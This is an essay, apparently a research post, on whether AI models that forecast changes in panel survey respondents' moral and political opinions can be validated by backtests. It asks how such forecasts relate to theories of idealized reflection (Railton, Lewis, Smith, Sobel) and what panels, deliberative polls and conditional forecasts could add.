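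Interviews show how similar moral change and noise can look. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which 20 people explained their choices between kidney patients aloud. One treated having one child and having two as equivalent, reasoning that a child's suffering at losing a parent is enormous in either case. Another couldn't decide and went with the years of life gained. Both ignored some of the information, but only the first gave a moral reason for ignoring it.

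Reflection can also make a rule more complicated. Four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining themselves. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, then decided that those hours might indicate quality of life after the transplant. An AI system that treated simpler rules as more considered would wrongly judge this person's later rule to be less considered than the first.

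Studies of other repeated choices have the same difficulty. In *Balancing the rota*, a study of nurses' preferences between shift patterns, aversion to losing whole weekends off grew stronger over 12 choices. The researchers could not tell whether the nurses were becoming clearer about their preferences, getting tired, or answering strategically. We also cannot attribute changed weights to learning and extra noise to fatigue, because learning and fatigue may each affect both the weights and the noise, as Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) note in *Learning and fatigue effects revisited*.

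The kidney data could still narrow down the explanations. People who simplify because they are tired should do so towards the end of a session and recover by the next one, while people who have settled on a considered rule should still be using it when the next session starts. Boredom with the whole study would be harder to rule out, because it might not wear off between sessions. The repeated pairs would also show whether people contradicted themselves more between sessions than within one. Keswani and colleagues don't report this comparison, but the published version of their paper links to the data, so others could make it.

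The people who completed all five sessions also described how they had decided. Those with stable answers said more features mattered to them than appeared in their fitted models. If they had deliberately adopted a simple rule, we might expect them to describe one. But this is weak evidence against reflection, because the models could have missed features that people used only to break ties. The difference between groups was also borderline, and it disappeared when people ranked the features.

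### Asking people why they changed

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested whether people change their moral judgments for reasons. They asked people three times, about a week apart, to rate on a scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. Between the first two rounds, an average of 14% of the 288 participants moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint.

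People who had changed sides were more likely than others to change in the third round. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as evidence against reasoned change, which they would expect to last. It does suggest a lot of noise, but a minority may still have changed for good. Following Kiley and Vaisey's logic, a more direct test would be whether more than half of those who changed sides kept their new answer.

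After the third round, participants said whether they had changed their mind about any dilemma because they had thought about it or discussed it outside the study. About 16% said they had, and these people accounted for 16% to 19% of the changes in answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that reasons explain only a small proportion of the changes. People who reported a reasoned change altered their answers about as often as everyone else, so a general question about changing one's mind is a poor way to identify which answers changed for a reason.

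### What a long panel would have to add

A panel that asked the same question twice in each wave could separate some of the noise from real change. Suppose 18% of people contradict themselves within a wave and 21.2% give different answers in two different waves. If everyone is equally noisy and those who change their mind switch sides completely, then

share who changed = (between-wave − within-wave) ÷ (1 − 2 × within-wave)

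which gives 3.2 ÷ 64, or 5%. As in any retest, people who remembered their first answer would make the noise look too small. A bad mood that lasts all day would also affect both answers in a wave, so the 5% could include temporary changes. Later waves would show how many of them lasted.

A "no preference" option would help identify indifference. To test for fatigue, the researchers could give a random half of the panel a much shorter questionnaire. If people simplified just as much with 20 questions as with 60, fatigue would be a less likely explanation.

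Response times are easy to record but hard to interpret. On the difficult pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' study, people took longer when they gave an answer that differed from their usual one. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the different answers, but people may have been slow because they were reconsidering their views or because they couldn't decide. Participants could go back before confirming a choice but did so less than 2% of the time, so they rarely noticed a slip.

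The panel survey should also ask for reasons in every wave, before anyone knows whether the answer will change. Suppose Anna opposed assisted dying in 2020 because she feared that families would pressure patients, and accepts it in 2024 because she has read about safeguards against such pressure. Those safeguards address her earlier fear. If she gives the same reasons both times but a different answer, noise is more likely. People can invent reasons afterwards, so a record from 2020 is better evidence of her earlier reasons than her memory in 2024.

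Finally, researchers could ask whether people endorse the change. They could show Anna both her answers without dates, ask which one she stands by and why, and ask again in a later wave. Hiding the dates would make it harder for her simply to defend her latest opinion. The question might prompt her to reconsider, so the researchers should ask only a random part of the panel. Even an endorsed change might not meet a theory's conditions for ideal reflection, but a backtest could at least score endorsed and unendorsed changes separately.

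This would require a very large panel. A panel of 10,000 would include about 160 durable changers, as estimated earlier. If researchers asked half of them whether they endorsed the change, and half of those did, a model's score on endorsed changes would depend on only 40 people.

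## From ordinary drift to idealized reflection

Even a model that identified everyone who durably changes their mind would predict only what people actually come to think, while the proposal needs a prediction of what they would think after ideal reflection. Whether skill at the first task carries over to the second depends on how much the tasks have in common and on which theory of reflection we use.

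### Two questions about Anna

In the backtest, a model predicts Anna's 2024 answer on assisted dying from her record up to 2020. The correct answer depends on what happened to her in between:

later answer = Anna's response to her actual history + response noise

For idealized reflection, the model has the same record but a different target:

reflective answer = Anna's response to the ideal conditions

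The reflective answer depends on a list of conditions that someone has to draw up.

It also depends on a starting date. In a footnote, Railton specifies that something is good for a person at a given time only if the facts that make it good exist at that time. The best advice for Anna could therefore change between 2020 and 2024, for instance if she became seriously ill. The essay that crazy88 co-wrote describes a related objection that the philosopher David Sobel made in 1994. Because a person's outlook changes over the years, she has many possible ideal advisers, and they may disagree. A prediction of Anna's reflective answer should include the date it starts from.

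Researchers can check a model without knowing the right answer. They could ask it to predict Anna's reflective answer from her survey record up to 2016, then again from her record up to 2020. If the prediction flips even though her survey answers varied only through response noise, it isn't reliable.

### What counts as ideal

Railton's ideal condition is the full information and sound reasoning of Lonnie-Plus, but he thinks the advice is right because of facts about Lonnie, not because of what Lonnie-Plus wishes. Lonnie needs clear fluids because he is dehydrated, and Lonnie-Plus recommends them because he knows this. Railton calls such facts the "reduction basis" of a person's interests. If he is right, a model could in principle work out what is good for Anna from facts about her, without simulating an ideal Anna.

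Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which he takes to be full imaginative acquaintance, a vivid and accurate idea of what the thing would be like. By valuing something, he means wanting to want it. Panels fit this definition poorly because interviewers ask Anna what the law should allow, but rarely whether she is glad to hold that opinion. The definition also refers to what "we" would value, so someone has to decide whose responses count.

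In Michael Smith's theory, what is right depends much less on the individual. In Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he argues that an action is right if the person would want to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One such principle might be that if you can relieve someone's pain, doing so is to that extent desirable. Every rational creature who reasoned by these principles would have the same desire. Smith accepts that there may be no such principles, in which case all judgments that an action is right are, strictly speaking, false.

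The choice of theory makes a large difference to the backtest. On Railton's theory, facts about Anna help determine what is good for her, so a model with detailed information about her has an advantage. On Smith's theory, her circumstances matter, but her upbringing matters only if it stops her reasoning well. He discusses Philippa Foot's example of the people of Leningrad, who loved their city because they grew up there. Nobody thinks a Berliner is mistaken for loving Berlin instead. Smith argues that we don't think of moral views this way, because we expect them to have reasons that would convince any rational creature. A model could do well on a panel by treating Anna's opinion of assisted dying as a product of her background, like love of a home city, but its success would be almost no evidence about her reflective answer in Smith's sense.

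Philosophers also disagree about why ideal conditions should matter at all. David Enoch compares them to maintaining a watch. We keep its battery charged because there is a correct time that the watch could get wrong. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if people's desires determine what is good for them, Enoch sees no reason to improve the desires first. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that ideal conditions give people an accurate understanding of what they are choosing between. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the tester might cleanse the person's palate between flavors and vary the order, even though only the person's taste determines the answer.

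Sobel is defending theories of well-being, but his reply suggests a standard for the backtest. A change of mind is better evidence about reflection if it came from a more accurate understanding of the options. For a question like assisted dying, Anna would also have to understand how the options affect other people.

### Why a backtest could be evidence

Both tasks require a model of how Anna responds to reasons and experience. A model that can't predict how she reacts to one article about safeguards probably can't predict how she would react to all the evidence at once.

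Railton sketches a way to reason from small changes in belief to the ideal state of full information. We often know how one new belief would affect a desire. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A person could acquire full information through a long series of such steps, so knowing the effects of the steps might help us predict the result. Railton also observes that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well. With a general theory of how beliefs and desires are connected, and enough facts about a person, we could predict what the ideal adviser would want without imagining an adviser. A model trained on thousands of people's records might learn part of such a theory, and a backtest would measure how well the model predicts small changes.

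The easier it is for a model to pass the backtest without understanding how people respond to reasons, the less a pass should raise our confidence that it has that understanding. Suppose we start out 30% confident that a model has it, and think that if it does, it has an 80% chance of passing.

| Chance of passing without understanding | Our confidence after a pass | Our confidence after a failure |
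|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 60% | 36% | 18% |

If the baseline is weak or the data has leaked, the second row is more realistic, and passing the test hardly changes our confidence. A hard test is more informative whether the model passes or fails.

A wrong prediction should lower our trust in a model only if the model could reasonably have gotten it right. Nobody could have known in 2020 that Anna's father would die in pain in 2022. A model could miss her change of mind and still be good at predicting how she responds to events. A fairer test would tell the model about the death and have it predict her response, as Li and colleagues did with imagined events over a few minutes. The description should come from a source that doesn't reveal her new opinion. This test is also closer to idealized reflection, where the theory specifies the conditions and the model predicts only the response.

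### Causes that reflection would exclude

Ordinary drift includes changes that no theory of ideal reflection would count as improvements, such as Anna giving in to her colleagues or copying a party leader. If most predictable drift comes from influences like these, a high score mainly shows that the AI can predict conformity.

To remove the effect of social pressure, a model has to estimate it. For example, predicting what Anna would think if her colleagues left her alone requires an estimate of how much they are influencing her. A defender of the backtest could point this out, but a model can predict the total change correctly while attributing it to the wrong causes.

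Railton is more hopeful, since he thinks experience tends to bring people's wants closer to what is good for them. He calls this the wants/interests mechanism. In his story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he sees a familiar 7-Up sign, buys a bottle and drinks several more over the next day. He recovers, and after a few more trips he has learned to want clear drinks when he feels ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. If ordinary drift usually worked this way, a model that forecast it would partly be forecasting how people's wants improve.

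But the mechanism depends on feedback, and Lonnie got his within a day. Anna's opinion about the law on assisted dying doesn't affect her health or mood in this way, though her friends might reward one answer or the other with their approval. Railton himself says that people often never recognize some of their most fundamental interests, and that they can learn from their culture to want things that are bad for them. His mechanism therefore supports backtests somewhat on questions about work or family life, where people experience the results of their choices, but much less on most moral and political questions.

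### Nobody in the panel has reached the ideal state

People who answer panel surveys have ordinary knowledge and limited time to think. Sobel mentions a common complaint that we couldn't know much about what a highly idealized person would want. Railton's small steps help only if the errors don't accumulate. Suppose reflection would take Anna through 20 changes of belief, and a model predicts her reaction to each with 95% accuracy. If the errors are independent, it will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. It could still reach the right conclusion, because some errors may not matter.

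The result may also depend on the order of the steps. Railton admits it is "a big 'if'" whether the order makes no difference. If Anna first reads about patients whose families pressured them to die, she may distrust every safeguard she reads about later. If she reads about the safeguards first, she may see the same cases as rare failures. Researchers could test this by giving people the same articles in random order and asking for their views some months later. If the order of only a dozen articles made a lasting difference, there might be no single reflective answer to predict.

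Sobel's other 1994 objections, as crazy88 and a co-author describe them, start from the claim that we can judge some lives only by living them. But living one life may leave a person unable to experience another without bias, so an ideal adviser might live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that remembering a life may be very different from living it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad. An adviser who lives a perfect life might also conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. In Anna's case, an adviser might have to know both what it is like to beg for help to die and what it is like to die because relatives insisted, and perhaps no single person could weigh both experiences fairly.

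Connie Rosati also criticized these theories for requiring full information. gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong essay on Sobel's argument, mentions the reply that someone with enough memory could appreciate different points of view. gwern's own reply is to lower the standard Sobel's objections assume, that the ideal judge must never make a mistake, because gwern argues that no moral system could guarantee this.

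Crazy88 and the co-author make a similar point about coherent extrapolated volition, which an AI would use to estimate people's values with reasonable accuracy, not to define them. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, from different starting dates and along different paths, and having the versions vote and trade. A researcher could also report how much the versions disagree. If 90 of 100 simulated Annas accepted assisted dying, the prediction would be less sensitive to the path than if 55 did. But all 90 could share the same error because they come from the same model.

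Panel data can't show that a model correctly predicts what people would value under idealized reflection, but researchers could partly test this by comparing the model's accuracy for people in ordinary conditions with its accuracy for people who have just spent a week studying the subject. If the model were much less accurate for those who had studied, we should have little trust in its predictions about people with full information.

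### A model that predicts no change

A model could score well by predicting that nobody changes, and then give Anna's current view as her reflective answer. On the question about abortion after rape, only about 1.6% of people seem to have durably changed their answer between two waves. A model that predicted no durable change would be right about more than 98% of people. If we took this as evidence about reflection, we would have to conclude that reflection hardly ever changes anyone's mind.

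Such a model has a skill of zero if the baseline is its own estimate of each person's attitude at the cutoff, as suggested earlier. The backtest then provides no evidence for the model's predictions about reflection, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. Anna may give the same answer about assisted dying for ten years because she has thought hard about it and no further evidence would change her mind, or because she has barely thought about it. Researchers couldn't tell which from her survey answers. They could learn more from people who had to confront the question, such as those who cared for a dying parent. If even these people rarely changed their minds, that would be some evidence that others wouldn't either.

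### Changes that people regret

Suppose that in 2022 Anna comes to accept assisted dying after watching a television drama. By 2026 she thinks the acting swayed her and regrets changing her mind. A model that forecast the 2022 change would still get full credit for it.

Researchers could ask the model to forecast her later judgment as well. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a formal version of this idea for AI systems that influence what their users want. They evaluate everything that happens to a person over a period, including changes in the person's preferences, from the standpoint of the preferences the person has at the end. The requirement is

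*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is the course of events, θ_T is the person's final preferences, and *D* measures how dissatisfied the person is in hindsight. The designers choose ε, the most dissatisfaction they will accept.

The result depends on the end date, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. If Anna was still happy with her new opinion in 2023, the change would pass an evaluation ending that year but not one ending in 2026.

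Endorsement can also result from the change itself. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. Successful manipulation may also leave no regret. If Anna joined a group that cut her off from other opinions, she might wholeheartedly endorse her new views. Kanwal and Tran therefore don't rely on endorsement alone. They also want people's preferences to fit together, their beliefs to stay accurate, and AI systems not to manipulate them.

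Regret can mislead too, for example if Anna's old friends shame her into returning to her former view. A model that forecasts regret would give us more information than one that forecasts only the change, but we would still have to decide which of Anna's later judgments to trust.

### Two models with the same score

Two models can make identical forecasts but imply different conclusions about what people would believe on reflection. Suppose 1,000 people opposed assisted dying in 2020, and the leaders of a liberal party came out in favor of it soon afterwards. Of these people, 400 identify with the party, and the same 400 support abortion rights because they think people should make decisions about their own bodies. The other 600 do neither.

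One model attributes changes of mind to party cues and predicts that people will follow their party's leaders. The other attributes them to people's efforts to be consistent and predicts that those who accept a principle about abortion will start to apply it to assisted dying.

| Opponents in 2020 | Party-cue forecast | Consistency forecast | Actually switched by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 who identify with the party and support abortion rights | 30% | 30% | 120 |
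| 600 who do neither | 5% | 5% | 30 |

Both models have a Brier score of 0.1125, compared with 0.15 for the last-answer baseline, which gives each a skill score of 25%. They assign each person the same probability, so they would get equal scores under any scoring rule.

Suppose Anna is one of the 400. To predict her reflective answer, the party-cue model removes the influence of party leaders, since someone with all the evidence has no need to follow them. This lowers her chance of switching to 5%, so the model predicts that she would still oppose assisted dying. The consistency model assumes that ideal reflection would complete her search for consistency, and gives her a 90% chance of accepting assisted dying. For the 120 people in Anna's group who did switch, the party-cue model implies that reflection would reverse most of the changes, while the consistency model implies that it would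 confirm them.

People who don't fit the pattern could help separate the models. Suppose the panel has 200 more opponents. Half identify with the party but oppose abortion rights, and the other half support abortion rights but don't identify with the party. If consistency is the cause, five of the first 100 and 30 of the second 100 will switch. On these 200 people, the consistency model's skill would be 26% and the party-cue model's would be −9%. It could also help to run an experiment in which some participants read the leaders' statement and others read an argument that compares assisted dying with abortion.

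Few people may break the pattern on highly partisan issues, and those who do may be unusual in other ways. Even if the consistency model clearly performed better, that wouldn't justify its 90% prediction, because Anna could also become consistent by rejecting abortion rights or by finding a relevant difference between the two issues. The people who switched show how some opponents resolved the conflict within four years of ordinary life. They might have resolved it differently with more time and information.

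### Scoring only some of the changes

Researchers could try to bring the backtest closer to reflection by counting only changes with approved causes. They might ask people why they changed their minds, then exclude changes that came from social pressure or party loyalty.

Choosing which changes count already relies on a theory of idealization. Suppose Anna changes her mind about assisted dying after watching her father die badly. On Lewis's theory, there is good reason to count this change, because she now has a more vivid idea of what such a death is like. The reason is weaker on Railton's theory, because she learns little from one death about how assisted dying laws work in practice. On Smith's theory, whether the change counts depends on whether the experience led her to a reason that should convince any rational creature. The researchers could publish a separate score for each theory.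 If a model did about equally well on all three, the choice of theory would matter less.

Researchers should select everyone who had the approved kind of experience, such as caring for a dying parent, and then test whether the model can predict who changed their mind and who didn't. If they scored the model only on people who changed, it could succeed by predicting change for everyone. Selecting people by experience also reduces the need to rely on their own explanations.

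Alternatively, researchers could score only the changes that participants endorse. Anna would then judge her change by her own standard instead of the researchers'. But if the change also altered that standard, her approval is weak evidence that ideal reflection would lead her to the same values.

### Following people after a deliberative poll

Deliberative polls improve the conditions in which people form their opinions. The organizers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to an event where they read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts. The organizers then survey the participants again.

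In September 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 American registered voters to discuss five national issues over a long weekend, in a deliberative poll called America in One Room. A control group answered the same questions without attending, and the researchers surveyed both groups again about a year later. The participants still differed from the control group in their voting intentions and actual voting, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement. A backtest would have to predict whether particular people kept the opinions they formed that weekend, and differences in voting don't show that.

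In a backtest built around such an event, a model would receive the briefing papers and each participant's earlier answers, then predict that person's answers right after the event and a year later. It would also predict how each participant would have answered without attending. Researchers could check the first set of predictions against the participants' actual answers and use the control group to check the second.

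The control group is necessary because some people would have changed their answers anyway. Suppose 75 of 500 participants have switched sides a year later, compared with 55 of 500 similar people who didn't attend. The event increased the number of switches by about 20, but nobody can tell which 20 of the 75 switched because of it. A model could correctly identify many of the 75 just by picking out people whose answers are unstable. To show that it can predict the effect of deliberation, it should also predict which kinds of people have the largest difference in switching rates between the two groups. With only 500 people in each group, such differences would be hard to measure precisely.

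Answers given a year later aren't necessarily a better guide to reflection than those given at the end of the event. Anna might accept assisted dying after hearing the evidence, then return to her old opinion because she has forgotten most of it. An ideally informed Anna wouldn't have forgotten. But she might also return to it because the friendly mood in her group had changed her mind. Researchers could remind her of the evidence before the final survey and see whether she changes her mind again.

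Participants are also far from fully informed after a weekend, and the organizers choose what goes into the briefing papers. Still, deliberative polls are a useful intermediate step. If a model had a skill of 20% in an ordinary panel but none among people who had deliberated, we should be very doubtful about its predictions for ideal reflection.

### Forecasts that depend on better conditions

Ghenis proposes forecasting what a population would think under better conditions, instead of what it will think in a given year. These conditions include material abundance, good information, time and institutions for deliberation, and freedom from political manipulation.

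Ghenis uses differences between income groups in the General Social Survey as evidence about the effects of abundance. People with higher incomes gave more liberal answers, and he points to a gap of 24 percentage points between income quarters as a sign of how far values could shift if everyone became richer. But the gap is between different people, and he acknowledges that education, urban living or other factors could explain it.

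A panel could test this directly. Suppose 1,000 people rise from the lowest income quarter to the highest. If income alone causes the 24-point gap, about 240 more of them should eventually give the liberal answer, after subtracting any change among similar people who stayed poor. If people who become rich were already more liberal beforehand, the increase should be much smaller. Keskintürk found that starting or losing a job usually has tiny effects on political views, which gives some reason to expect a small effect here, although neither event is much like permanent abundance.

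The conditions about deliberation and manipulation are harder to test because no country meets them. If acceptance of same-sex relations kept falling after the 2024 reversal, a forecaster could always say that people hadn't deliberated enough or that politicians had misled them.

He also recognizes that choosing the conditions is a political decision. A forecast that assumes democratic deliberation will differ from one that assumes continued inequality and polarized media. He argues that even an accurate forecast of people's considered values wouldn't automatically justify aligning AI with those values.

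Researchers can make conditional forecasts testable by choosing conditions they can create. For example, a model might predict that support for assisted dying will rise by 5 to 10 points more among people who attend a two-day deliberative event than among a control group, and that at least half of this difference will remain after a year. It could also predict which participants are most likely to change their views. If the organizers recorded these predictions before the event, researchers could check both the group and individual forecasts against the results.
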